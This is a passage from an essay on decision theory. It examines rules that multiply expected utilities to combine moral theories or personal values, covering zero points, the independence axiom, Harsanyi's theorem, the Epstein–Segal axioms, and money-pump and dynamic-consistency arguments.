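A badly placed zero point can even make the agent follow a theory that it barely believes. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), the agent has 99% credence in the first theory and 1% in the second, and the second theory's zero point is at 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition under which the agent chooses the second option for certain, and here it is met if the first theory's zero point is more than 99 units below its worse option. Measured from the zero points, switching to the first option would then raise the first theory's value by at most about 1% but reduce the second theory's value to zero. They say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, partly because it is unclear where the zero point should be.

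### Moving the zero points further away

Lowering the zero points can make a lottery disappear. Suppose option A is worth (3, 0), option B is worth (0, 1), and the two components have equal weights. With both zero points at 0, a fair coin flip is best. If we lower both zero points by c, a lottery with probability p of A scores

$$(3p+c)(1-p+c)$$

This changes with p at the rate 3 + 2c − 6p, so the best chance of A is ½ + c/3. It is 50% at c = 0, 70% at c = 0.6 and 100% at c = 1.5. For any higher c, the agent still takes A for certain. At c = 1.5, A is worth (4.5, 1.5) and B is worth (1.5, 2.5). Switching from A to B would therefore reduce the first component by two thirds and increase the second by two thirds, which is the borderline in the ratio test.

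If we keep lowering the zero points, the product rule turns into the weighted-sum rule. When c is large compared with the utilities $x_i$, the logarithm of each term is close to a straight line, and

$$\sum_i w_i\ln(x_i+c)\;\approx\;\ln c+\frac{1}{c}\sum_i w_i\,x_i$$

Since ln c is the same for every lottery, the ranking depends more and more on the weighted sum alone. A gain of one unit from 1,000 and a loss of one unit from 1,000 are almost the same size in percentage terms, so it no longer matters much which component already has more. The weighted sum here is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks higher. The agent still prefers a coin flip only when the two options' weighted sums are equal or nearly so.

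An agent can't avoid the problem just by putting its zero points very far away, where their exact position hardly matters, because it must still decide how far to lower one compared with the other. Lowering both by c treats one unit of the first component as comparable to one unit of the second, and those units are arbitrary. Suppose we instead lower each zero point by the same multiple f of what is at stake in that component, which is 3f for the first and f for the second. The score becomes 3(p + f)(1 − p + f), and a fair coin flip is best however large f is, though its lead shrinks as f grows. At f = 10, its geometric mean is only about 0.1% higher than that of either option.

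More generally, if we lower each component i's zero point by $c\,r_i$, the ranking approaches the one given by the sum of $w_i x_i/r_i$ as $c$ grows. The ratios between these distances act as exchange rates between the components. An agent with very distant zero points therefore has to compare the components' units, which the product rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### How much would the agent pay for a coin flip?

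The zero point also affects one of the sharpest objections to the product rule. Peitler imagines an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. To isolate the value of randomizing, Peitler removes the usual reasons for it. The two people care only about who ends up with the item, not how the arbitrator decides, and the arbitrator is unbiased and doesn't know who they are. The arbitrator has a device that destroys the item with some probability q and otherwise gives it to either person with equal probability. Because the device may destroy the item, using it can't be just a way to break a tie.

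Nash's solution recommends the device for any q below 1. Giving the item to one person outright scores 1 × 0 = 0, while the device scores above 0 because it gives each person an expected utility of (1 − q)/2. The rule therefore ranks the device above handing the item over even if the device would destroy the item 99 times out of 100. Peitler objects that this sacrifices nearly all of the available value when only one person can have the item anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution allows the same loss, whereas Peitler's own rule allows none. In the two-job case, the equivalent is a person who would rather take a 99% risk of getting neither job than choose one.

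This result depends on the zero point being exactly at the value of going without the item. If we lower both zero points by c, where 1 is the value of the item, giving the item to one person is worth (1 + c, c). The device is worth (1 − q)/2 + c to each person. The two scores are equal when

$$\Bigl(\frac{1-q}{2}+c\Bigr)^2=c(1+c)$$

so the highest acceptable probability of destruction is

$$q^*=1-2\bigl(\sqrt{c(1+c)}-c\bigr)$$

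| c | Highest acceptable probability of destruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (any probability below it is acceptable) |
| 0.01 | about 0.82 |
| 0.1 | about 0.54 |
| 1 | about 0.17 |
| 10 | about 0.02 |
| 100 | about 0.002 |

The risk the arbitrator accepts falls quickly at first and then roughly in proportion to 1/(4c). If the item would double each person's utility, the arbitrator accepts a 17% risk of destroying it. If it would add only a tenth, the accepted risk is about 2%. The arbitrator would therefore sacrifice almost everything for a coin flip only when losing leaves someone at or very near zero. That is a reasonable description of Peitler's case, where failing to agree would leave both people without the item. It is less convincing for a person choosing between jobs, since someone who turns down the research job may still have books, colleagues and free evenings.

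A weaker form of the objection holds at every value of c. The square root of c(1 + c) is always less than c + ½, so an agent that follows the product rule will always accept at least a small risk of losing the item in order to use the device. If the item isn't lost, the device only produces one of the two results that the arbitrator could have chosen without that risk. An expected-utility maximizer wouldn't accept any risk for this.

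Setting the zero point at the random dictator point doesn't solve the rule's problem either. Each person's zero point would then be ½, and any chance of destruction would leave both of them below it. Giving the item to one person would also leave the other below it. If an ordinary coin flip isn't available, no option is admissible under the rule.

### One decision or several?

An agent can also get different answers by grouping its decisions differently. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Example 6, Jenny faces two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and to a common-sense moral theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one over letting two die, but it cares much more about where the money goes,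 and favours extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours the homeless but is strongly opposed to killing. The table gives the utilitarian value first and the common-sense value second:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Donate to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny takes the two choices separately, each is a conflict between two equally weighted theories over two options. Under the product rule, with each theory's zero point at its worse option, she should toss a fair coin both times. All four combinations are then equally likely, and each theory's expected utility is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0. If she instead applies the rule to all four combinations as one decision, with the zero points at −10, she should let the two die and donate to reducing extinction risk. This has a certain utility of 9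 on each theory, so both theories rank it above the separate coin flips.

Describing the two choices separately leaves out how much is at stake in each according to each theory. Letting two die rather than killing one is 1 unit worse on the utilitarian theory and 19 units better on the common-sense theory. Donating to reduce extinction risk is 19 units better on the utilitarian theory and 1 unit worse on the common-sense theory. The product rule can't use this information within a single choice between two options, because its ranking doesn't depend on the units used to measure each theory's utilities.

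Considering a choice together with others has much the same effect as lowering its zero points. If Jenny has already decided to donate to reducing extinction risk, the utilitarian theory's utility in the joint decision is at least 19 units above its zero point. Killing would raise it only from 19 to 20, a gain of about 5%, and would lower the common-sense theory's utility from 19 to 0. When Jenny considers the killing by itself, all of each theory's utility seems to be at stake. An agent that could plan its whole life as one decision would seldom need to toss a coin over small matters, since each component would usually get plenty of utility from other choices. Coin flips would matter mainly for large choices that the agent can't divide or offset.

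Nobody can plan like that, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count the example against the rule. A usable theory has to give roughly the same advice for many ways of dividing up a life, since no division is privileged. The weighted-sum rule does this in Jenny's case. In the table's units, letting two die and donating to reduce extinction risk each have a total advantage of 18, so the rule recommends both whether she decides separately or jointly. But this works only if the units stay fixed. If each theory's utilities were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within every choice, as in Peitler's own rule when the worse outcomes are the zero points, the weighted-sum rule would rate the two options equally in each separate choice.

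When a choice repeats, a person following the product rule has another way to avoid the coin. Suppose they can devote each of two free weekends to either research or family, and each weekend is worth 1 to the value that gets it. Flipping a coin each time gives each value an expected total of 1, for a score of 1. Alternating also gives each value 1, so it scores the same, but it removes the 50% chance that one value gets both weekends. Giving both weekends to the same value scores 0. Someone who considers the weekends together therefore doesn't need a coin, although the product rule still permits one.

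With an odd number of weekends, there is still a small reason to toss a coin for the last one. For three weekends, a two-to-one split scores 2, while alternating for two and tossing a coin for the third gives each value an expected 1.5 and scores 2.25. For 101 weekends, the scores are 2,550 and 2,550.25. The advantage of randomizing is negligible once the person can take turns many times.

An agent may also leave out useful options. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online post, describes Alice and Bob dividing a set of tokens that matter much more to Bob. Nash's solution gives some tokens to each. But if they can also exchange money, both can do better by having Bob take all the tokens and pay Alice. The mistake was to consider only divisions of the tokens. Money can't compensate one of a person's values for a loss to another, but the person can make trade-offs across decisions,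 as Jenny does when she overrides each of her two theories on the question that matters less according to that theory.

### One value or two?

Finally, the agent has to decide how many components it has. As with copies of a moral theory, listing a value twice makes no difference as long as the two copies share its weight and keep its zero point. But if research, its copy and family life each had a weight of ⅓, research would have ⅔ of the total, and the best lottery would give the research job a probability of ⅔. So the weights need some basis other than the number of entries on the list. For moral theories, that basis is the agent's credences, which don't rise when it describes the same theory twice. Personal values don't come with credences, so it is less clear what should determine their weights.

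Splitting a value into parts that differ is a harder case. Suppose research consists of teaching and discovery, and its utility is the average of the two. One job offers teaching worth 1 and discovery worth 0, while another offers the reverse. Both are worth ½ for family life, and research and family life have equal weights. If research is a single component, each job has utilities of (½, ½) for research and family life. A coin flip between the jobs has the same expected utilities, so all three options tie with a geometric mean of ½.

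Suppose the person counts teaching and discovery as separate values, each with half of research's weight. The jobs become (1, 0, ½) and (0, 1, ½), and both score 0. A fair coin flip gives (½, ½, ½) and still scores ½. The person now strictly prefers the coin flip to both jobs, and by Peitler's calculation would accept a large risk of losing out on teaching and discovery altogether to get it. The jobs and the total weight on research haven't changed. The weighted-sum rule would rank everything as before, because the two halves of research add up to the same total as research itself. Under the product rule, whether to toss a coin can depend on whether a person counts research as one value or two, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

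## How does this break the independence axiom?

Under the independence axiom, mixing the same third lottery into two lotteries never changes how they rank. The product rule violates this axiom in the choice between the two jobs. Take jobs A and B as the two lotteries, and job A again as the third. An equal mixture of A with A is just job A, while an equal mixture of B with A is the coin flip. Since A and B tie, the axiom requires job A and the coin flip to tie as well, but the product rule ranks the coin flip higher.

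Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make this argument with a donor, James, who can spend a budget on poverty or on animal welfare. He is unsure how much animal suffering counts, and a different cause is far more valuable under each of his two moral theories. Let L and N both be giving everything to poverty, and let M be giving everything to animal welfare. If the two gifts tie, independence requires a lottery between them to tie with both, but the lottery can have a higher product of expected utilities. To apply the axiom to a rule that only selects options from a menu, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt interpret "y is at least as good as x" as "the agent may choose y when x and y are the only options".

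Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count this violation as an objection in itself, because any theory of moral uncertainty that really differs from maximising expected choiceworthiness must break at least one axiom of expected utility theory. They are troubled instead that the product rule can be indifferent between splitting a budget in half and tossing a fair coin for all of it. This happens when each theory's utility rises in proportion to the money spent on its favoured cause, since the split and the toss then give both theories the same expected utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation would be just as happy to toss a coin for all of it. They consider the reply that many donors' coin tosses would add up to a split anyway, but they would rather settle what one uncertain person should do before considering coordination with others.

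### Atlanta, Boston and California

An agent that follows the product rule can also violate independence when no options tie and nobody wants to toss a coin. Garrabrant's example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. The couple is the agent, and the spouses are its components. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would move there if those were the only options.

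Bob then hears about a job in California. California would be much better for him than either city, and about as good as Boston for Alice. They estimate an 80% chance that he gets an offer, in which case they will move there. If he doesn't get one, they choose to go to Atlanta. Bob's preferences are already well satisfied in expectation, so they follow Alice's preference in the remaining 20% of cases.

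Garrabrant gives no utilities. The numbers below are purely illustrative, with equal weights and both zero points at 0:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Boston | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| California | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.1148 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta when comparing the two cities alone. Both plans add the same 80% chance of California, so independence requires Boston to be the better fallback too, but the product rule ranks Atlanta as the better fallback.

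The percentage changes explain the reversal. Without California, choosing Atlanta over Boston triples Alice's utility and cuts Bob's by 80%, so the product falls to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of what it was. With an 80% chance of California, the same change of city raises Alice's expected utility by 40% and lowers Bob's by only about 9%, so the product rises by about 28%. Living in Atlanta is still just as bad for Bob, but the loss from choosing it is now a small share of a much larger expected utility.

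California doesn't have to be likely for this to happen. If its probability is q, the plan with Atlanta as the fallback outscores the plan with Boston by

$$-0.02+0.2q-0.18q^2$$

This is negative when q is below 1/9 and positive when q is between 1/9 and 1, so the couple's fallback changes once the chance of California exceeds about 11%.

With these numbers, the couple would prefer a lottery between Atlanta and Boston to either city if California were unavailable. A lottery with a 37.5% chance of Atlanta and a 62.5% chance of Boston scores about 0.061, more than Boston's 0.05. But the product rule can reverse a ranking even when no lottery between two options is better than both. Of the options worth (1, 0.8) and (0.5, 1), discussed earlier, the first scores higher than the second and every mixture of the two. After mixing each with an 80% chance of an option worth (1, 0), they become (1,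 0.16) and (0.9, 0.2). Their scores are 0.16 and 0.18, so the second is now better.

Mixing in a third lottery N can't reverse the ranking if N leaves every component at its zero point, because all the expected utilities then shrink by the same factor and the scores stay in the same order. The ranking can change only when N gives some components proportionally more than others, as California does for Bob.

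### Two ways to give up independence

The example of the two jobs departs further from expected utility theory than the example of Alice and Bob. *Mixture Symmetry and Quadratic Utility* (Chew, Epstein and Segal, 1991) explains the difference with a triangle whose points represent all the lotteries over three outcomes. An indifference curve connects lotteries that are equally good. Independence makes these curves straight and parallel. A weaker axiom, betweenness, requires only that any mixture of two equally good lotteries be as good as each of them, so the curves are straight but can have different slopes.

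The product rule breaks betweenness as well as independence. An agent that satisfies betweenness can still reverse its ranking as Alice and Bob do, because that requires only a change in the slope of its indifference curves. But it can never strictly prefer a coin flip between two tied options to either one, because that requires an indifference curve that bends. So someone can find the couple's plan reasonable without having to prefer the coin flip between the two jobs.

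Experiments on choices between gambles give the product rule little support here. Chew and colleagues cite a 1976 experiment by Coombs and Huang that found a 45% rate of betweenness violations. People favoured the mixture in 59% of these violations and were averse to it in the other 41%. So people don't always treat a mixture of tied gambles as a tie, but they differ about whether the mixture is better or worse.

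### What the product rule keeps

The product rule satisfies the other three axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, at least for lotteries that leave no component below its zero point. Mixing such lotteries always gives another lottery of this kind, so the axioms make sense for this restricted set. The ranking is complete and transitive because each lottery's score is a single number. It is continuous because the score of a mixture of L and N changes without jumps as the odds change, so if M's score lies between theirs, some mixture of L and N has exactly M's score.

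The rule also satisfies unanimity, the requirement that a lottery with higher expected utility for every component be preferred. If every factor in a product of non-negative numbers rises, so does the product. Economists call conditions of this kind Pareto conditions, and De Meyer and Mongin (1995) set out several versions. The product rule satisfies three of them without exception:

- If every component is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent.
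- If every component finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the agent.
- If every component strictly prefers one lottery, so does the agent.

A stricter version requires the agent to prefer a lottery that is better for one component and no worse for the rest. The product rule meets this requirement when every component is above its zero point, but can violate it when one is not. For example, (1, 0) is better than (½, 0) for the first component and no worse for the second, yet both score 0.

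### Harsanyi's theorem

No ranking that combines conflicting components can satisfy unanimity and all four axioms unless it is a weighted sum. This follows from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi's components were the members of a society. Suppose that each of them ranks lotteries by expected utility, that society's ranking also satisfies the four axioms, and that society is indifferent whenever all its members are. Society's utility function must then have the form

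$$u=\sum_i a_i u_i+b$$

where the $a_i$ and $b$ are constants. With the stricter Pareto condition above, all the $a_i$ can be positive. Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, as Epstein and Segal (1992) note in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, but others have since proved the theorem rigorously.

We can illustrate the proof with the two jobs by assuming that A and B tie and adding a third outcome, worth (0, 0), in which the person gets neither job.

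1. Lotteries with the same expected utilities for both values must tie, because each value is indifferent between them. We can therefore rank pairs of expected utilities instead of lotteries.
2. By independence, every mixture of A and B ties with both. These mixtures are the pairs whose two numbers add up to 1.
3. Mix each of these pairs with a chance 1 − s of getting neither job. By independence, the results must still tie with one another. They are the pairs whose numbers add up to s.
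4. A larger s is better. The pair (s/2, s/2) improves for both values as s grows, so unanimity requires the agent to prefer it.

The agent therefore ranks every lottery by the sum of its two expected utilities. If the agent preferred A to B, continuity would give some probability $q$ for which it is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives job A with probability $q$ and neither job otherwise. By the same reasoning, it would then rank lotteries by the weighted sum $x_1+q\,x_2$. The product rule violates the second step of this proof because it ranks the mixtures of A and B above both jobs.

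The general proof has the same structure. If the agent is indifferent between two options whenever all its components are, its ranking can depend only on the list of their expected utilities. Independence, with the other axioms, lets us represent the ranking by a number that is linear in the probabilities, which means that the number for a mixture is the average of the numbers for its parts, weighted by their probabilities. The components' expected utilities are linear in the probabilities too. Only a weighted sum, with or without an added constant, can combine those expected utilities into a number that is also linear in the probabilities.

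Independence and unanimity therefore require the agent to trade off its components' utilities at a fixed rate, regardless of how much utility each already expects. The theorem doesn't determine this rate. Alice and Bob have no fixed rate, because the weight given to Bob's loss in Atlanta depends on how likely California is.

An agent can keep independence and give up unanimity instead. The reversed procedure from the beginning does this by multiplying the utilities within each outcome and then averaging the products. Suppose a third job is worth (0.4, 0.4). Its product is 0.16, whereas the coin flip between A and B has an average product of 0, so this agent takes the third job. That choice violates unanimity because the coin flip would give both research and family life a higher expected utility, ½ instead of 0.4.

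Many philosophers and economists value the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) credits Harsanyi with giving compelling arguments for adding up well-being, which earlier utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick took for granted. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) notes that others, including the economist Amartya Sen, dispute this use of the theorem. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) argues that welfare analysis based on Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism can overlook how benefits are distributed. These disputes are about what the weighted sum means for ethics. They don't exempt the product rule from the theorem, which holds whatever the components' utilities measure.

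### What Epstein and Segal put in place of independence

If independence has to go, the question is what should replace it. Simply dropping the axiom would permit almost any way of combining the components' expected utilities that respects unanimity. Epstein and Segal look for something more definite. They write about a society that has to allocate a good it can't divide, and they want it to be able to prefer a fair lottery to giving the good to one person outright, as the economist Peter Diamond had urged in 1967. They keep expected utility for the individuals, continuity and the strict Pareto condition, and replace society's independence axiom with two others:

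- **Randomization preference.** If society is indifferent between two lotteries, but at least one person strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second, a fair coin flip between the lotteries is better than either.
- **Mixture symmetry.** If society is indifferent between two lotteries, swapping their probabilities in a mixture makes no difference. A 60% chance of the first and 40% of the second is as good as a 40% chance of the first and 60% of the second.

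The argument for mixture symmetry is that when society is indifferent between two lotteries, it has judged that the competing claims balance. Preferring a 60:40 mixture of the lotteries to a 40:60 mixture would contradict that judgment by favouring one side. Independence implies mixture symmetry because it makes both mixtures tie with the original lotteries, but it rules out randomization preference. Given the other conditions, the two new axioms together mean that a fair coin is the unique best way to randomize between tied lotteries, unless everyone is indifferent between them.

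Epstein and Segal prove that a society satisfies all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities,

$$W(x)=\sum_i\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_i x_j+\sum_i b_i\,x_i$$

that increases with each person's utility and is strictly quasi-concave, meaning that an even mixture of two tied but different lists of utilities always scores higher than both. Any other scoring that produces the same order also counts. The weighted sum fails because it leaves the mixture tied.

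### Does the product rule qualify?

With two equally weighted components, the product is $x_1x_2$, a quadratic function that Epstein and Segal use as an example of a social welfare function. The covariance formula from earlier confirms that it satisfies mixture symmetry. A mixture's score is the average of the options' own products minus the covariance of the two utilities. When the options tie, that average is the same whatever the chance p of the first option. The covariance depends on p only through the factor p(1 − p), so swapping p and 1 − p leaves the mixture's score unchanged. The theorem covers the product only where both components are positive, since that is where the product satisfies the stricter Pareto condition.

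Unequal weights generally break the symmetry. Give the first component a weight of ⅔ and the second a weight of ⅓, so that the agent ranks lotteries by $x_1^2x_2$. Options worth (1, 4) and (2, 1) then tie, with a score of 4 each. The mixtures score as follows:

| Chance of (1, 4) | Expected utilities | $x_1^2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1.75, 1.75) | about 5.36 |
| 50% | (1.5, 2.5) | about 5.63 |
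| 75% | (1.25, 3.25) | about 5.08 |

The 25% and 75% mixtures are mirror images but don't tie, and the best mixture gives the first option a 4/9 chance instead of ½. Three components can break the symmetry even when their weights are equal. If we list the first component twice, the options become (1, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 1), and the plain product of the three utilities gives the same scores as in the table. Rescaling the scores can't restore the symmetry, because mixture symmetry depends only on which lotteries tie.

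Epstein and Segal's axioms therefore support the product rule in only a small part of its range. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use credences as weights, but two theories will rarely have credences of exactly 50% each, and most people have more than two values. Other versions of the rule still prefer mixtures of tied options in most cases, but they don't treat the two sides of the tie evenly. A defender might reply that a component with more weight should get better odds. That is plausible for two jobs that each leave one value at zero, because that tie is little evidence that the values' claims balance. It is less convincing for (1, 4) and (2, 1), because the agent already used the weights to rank those options as equally good.

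Even for two equal components, the axioms don't single out the product. Epstein and Segal give a family of examples, which for two components is

$$\lambda\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)+2x_1x_2$$

with λ at least 0 and below 1. At λ = 0, this ranks lotteries by their product. As λ approaches 1, it approaches $(x_1+x_2)^2$, which ranks them by their sum. For the original two jobs, each job scores λ and the fair coin flip scores (1 + λ)/2, so the coin flip always wins, but by less and less as λ rises. An agent could therefore prefer the coin flip without letting one component at zero cancel everything the other gains. But for any λ above 0, measuring research in different units can change the ranking, so the agent has to compare units across its components. Only the product avoids that.

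Epstein and Segal don't extend the symmetry argument to three lotteries, because doing so would make randomization worthless. Under that extension, if three lotteries tie, swapping the probabilities of any two of them in a mixture would make no difference. If the third lottery is the same as the second, swapping the probabilities of the first and third changes the overall probability of the first, so every mixture would have to tie. They argue that the third lottery upsets the balance between the other two, which makes the swap less compelling.

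*Social welfare functions and fairness* objects to Epstein and Segal's whole approach, arguing that they describe society's concern for fair procedures as if it were an attitude to uncertain prospects. If allocation procedures themselves count as social states, the paper argues, people can value a fair draw directly, and society's ranking can remain a weighted sum of individual utilities. For Alice and Bob, this would mean treating "Atlanta, after a good chance of California" as a different outcome from "Atlanta". Their plan would then no longer violate independence, because the two comparisons would involve different outcomes. But the spouses' own utilities would have to reflect the difference, and in the example they don't. Alice and Bob each value Atlanta the same with or without the lost chance, and only the couple's combined ranking takes that chance into account.

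## What does the agent do once the coin has landed?

A coin flip always leaves the agent with an option that it ranked below the flip. With equal weights and the earlier options worth (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the flip scores 0.5625 and each option scores 0.5. If the agent applies the product rule afresh each time the coin lands, a new flip always scores higher than the option it has just received, so it will want to flip again after every flip.

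Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe this problem for any ranking that places a coin flip above two tied options. They add that the problem looks worse when the options don't tie. If the second option is worth (0.5, 0.98), it scores 0.49, and the flip scores 0.555. When the coin picks the second option, an agent that chooses afresh takes the first option instead, because it scores higher, so the agent can't really use the coin.

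### Paying to flip again

Suppose again that the two options are tied, that the first flip carries no penalty, and that each further flip subtracts 0.03 from both components. After each flip, the agent compares the option the coin landed on with flipping again. In the table, the coin lands on the first option each time, but the scores are the same if it lands on the second.

| Fees already paid | Option in hand | Its score | Expected utilities from another flip | Score of another flip |
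|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.500 | (0.72, 0.72) | 0.518 |
| 1 | (0.97, 0.47) | 0.456 | (0.69, 0.69) | 0.476 |
| 2 | (0.94, 0.44) | 0.414 | (0.66, 0.66) | 0.436 |

The agent pays in all three rounds. By the second fee, each component's expected utility is only 0.69, which gives a score of 0.476. This is less than the 0.5 that either original option would have scored without the coin.

The agent still prefers another flip as it loses utility. If m is the average of the two utilities from its current option, that option scores (m + ¼)(m − ¼) = m² − 0.0625, and another flip scores (m − 0.03)². The flip scores higher whenever m is below about 1.06, and here m starts at 0.75 and only falls. The largest fee the agent would accept also rises, from about 0.043 in the first round to 0.047 in the third.

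After the agent has paid 17 fees, the losing component is below its zero point. Keeping the coin's result is then inadmissible, but another flip is still admissible, so the agent keeps paying. It stops only after 25 fees, when it has no admissible choice left. One component ends up with 0.25 and the other with −0.25, although either original option would have given both at least 0.5.

A money-pump argument against a preference describes a situation in which an otherwise rational agent with that preference pays for something it could have kept for free (Gustafsson 2022, *Money-Pump Arguments*). The agent must know in advance what choices it will face, since losing to someone with better information need not be irrational. The agent in the table might not meet this condition, because it treats every flip as if it were the last.

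### Does foresight help?

An agent that knows which offers are coming can work backwards from the last one. If there will be only one offer of a further flip, working backwards doesn't change the agent's choice. Whichever way the free flip lands, another flip scores 0.518 and the option in hand scores 0.5, so the agent pays for another flip. Each component's expected utility is therefore 0.72 from the start, but it would be 0.75 if the agent were going to decline.

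Foresight does help when there are two offers and the second comes only if the agent accepts the first. The agent knows it would accept the second offer, so it declines the first to avoid paying twice and ending up with a score of 0.476. With three offers, it accepts the first because it knows it will decline the second. In these cases, looking ahead limits the loss to one fee but doesn't always prevent it.

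Before the free flip, an agent that expects a single offer would pay up to 0.03 per component to have that offer withdrawn. It would also rather commit to acting on the coin before seeing how it lands. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend a similar aversion to information in someone who uses a coin to give two people equal chances of a good. That person has to decide who gets the good on heads and who on tails before learning the result, or the coin can't equalize their chances. An agent that can commit in this way escapes the pump, but it may have to pay to do so.

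### A plan that every component would reject

The product rule satisfies unanimity in a single choice, but an agent that reapplies it at each step in a sequence of choices can still do worse by every component's standards. When offered one paid flip, the agent pays, even though expected utility is higher for both components if it declines.

Gustafsson has shown that ex-ante prioritarianism has the same problem. Prioritarians hold that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, and the ex-ante version applies this to each person's expected well-being. It scores a lottery by

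$$\sum_i f\bigl(U_i(L)\bigr)$$

where f is increasing and strictly concave, so each extra unit of expected well-being adds less to the score. If f is the logarithm and expected utilities are measured from the zero points, this is the product rule with equal weights.

In Gustafsson's case, a fair coin decides which of two choices comes up. The numbers here are illustrative:

| | Compromise | Lopsided option |
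|---|---|---|
| Heads | (1, 1) | (1.7, 0.5) |
| Tails | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1.7) |

The compromise scores 1 and each lopsided option scores 0.85, so an agent that chooses afresh takes the compromise on both heads and tails. Each component then expects 1. If the agent took the lopsided option on both heads and tails, each would expect ½ × 1.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.1. Before the coin lands, both components would therefore reject the plan the agent will carry out. The agent can't avoid this problem by refusing to randomize, because nobody is offering to sell it a coin flip and both of the later choices are between sure options.

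Gustafsson's formula uses the same f for everyone, so it covers the product rule directly only when the weights are equal. But the construction works for any weights. It starts with two options, x and y, that tie but have an even mixture that scores higher. A compromise, z, is slightly worse than the mixture for every component but still scores higher than x and y. A fair coin decides whether the agent chooses between x and z or between y and z. The agent takes z either way, although taking x in one case and y in the other would give every component more in expectation. For example, with weights of ⅔ and ⅓, (1, 4) and (2, 1) tie at 4 on the scale used earlier, and their even mixture is (1.5, 2.5). A compromise worth (1.4, 2.4) scores about 4.7. In the repeated-flip case, the paid flip worth (0.72, 0.72) corresponds to z.

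A defender could say that the better plan was never really available, because the agent knew it wouldn't follow through. Gustafsson replies that the agent fails to follow through only because of the principle it uses to choose, and the argument is a test of that principle.

Gustafsson (2020) argues more generally, in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, that an agent that violates independence will have to act against its own preferences in some sequence of choices. The argument needs the weakest assumptions when the agent strictly prefers A to B but reverses that preference after both are mixed with C, and notably stronger ones when A and B tie. An agent that multiplies expected utilities may prefer a coin flip between two tied options, but it also has reversals of the first kind, so the weaker assumptions are enough. For example, it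 strictly prefers (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.98). Mixing each equally with (1, 0.5) leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into a coin flip between the two, which the agent prefers to (1, 0.5).

### Risks already borne

Bradley and Stefánsson set out three assumptions behind arguments of this kind. The agent judges a plan by the lottery it produces, carries out the plan it judged best, and at each later point considers only what can still happen. An agent whose preferences violate independence can't always satisfy all three. The main replies defending the product rule reject the third assumption.

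In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argues that a risk the agent has already borne can still matter to its later choices, even if the risked outcome did not occur. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. When the coin favours her daughter and her son asks for another toss, she refuses because he has already had his chance.

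As Dekel and colleagues explain, Machina derives the agent's later preferences from its earlier ones, taking account of the risks it has borne, so the two can't come apart. The agent doesn't compare the option in hand with a new flip. It compares complete policies, using the odds from before the first flip:

| Policy | Expected utilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the result of the free flip | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.563 |
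| Pay for another flip only if the coin picks the first option | (0.61, 0.86) | 0.525 |
| Pay for another flip whichever option it picks | (0.72, 0.72) | 0.518 |

Accepting the result scores highest, so the agent refuses the second flip. Even a free second flip would lower the score if the agent took it only when the coin picked the first option, because the second option's overall chance would rise to ¾. The expected utilities would then be (0.625, 0.875), with a score of 0.547 instead of 0.563. Bradley and Stefánsson give the same answer to the puzzle about tossing again, since a second toss would leave one person with an overall chance of ¾ and the other with ¼. If the agent would flip again after either result, the overall odds would be even, so a free second flip would not change the score.

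### Resolute and updateless agents

In 1990, the philosopher Edward McClennen developed a theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, chooses the best one and carries it out, even if it would choose differently at a later step by considering that step alone. Such an agent won't pay to change its plan.

An updateless agent also keeps to the policy that was best before the flip, but it doesn't need to have chosen that policy then. It knows how the coin landed and still ranks policies by the earlier odds. Garrabrant uses this idea to defend Alice and Bob, who plan to live in Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job in California. When the job falls through, a couple choosing afresh would pay to switch to Boston, although they could have planned on Boston for free. Garrabrant says that Alice and Bob don't want to switch, because Bob did very well in the cases where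 he got the job and can accept a loss in this one.

An updateless agent can make these later choices with the weighted sum described earlier, keeping the weights $w_i/x_i$ from before the free flip, where $x_i$ is what component i expects under the best policy. At that point both components expect 0.75, so their weights are equal. After the flip, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both add up to 1.5, while another flip with its fee adds up to 1.44, so the agent won't pay for it.

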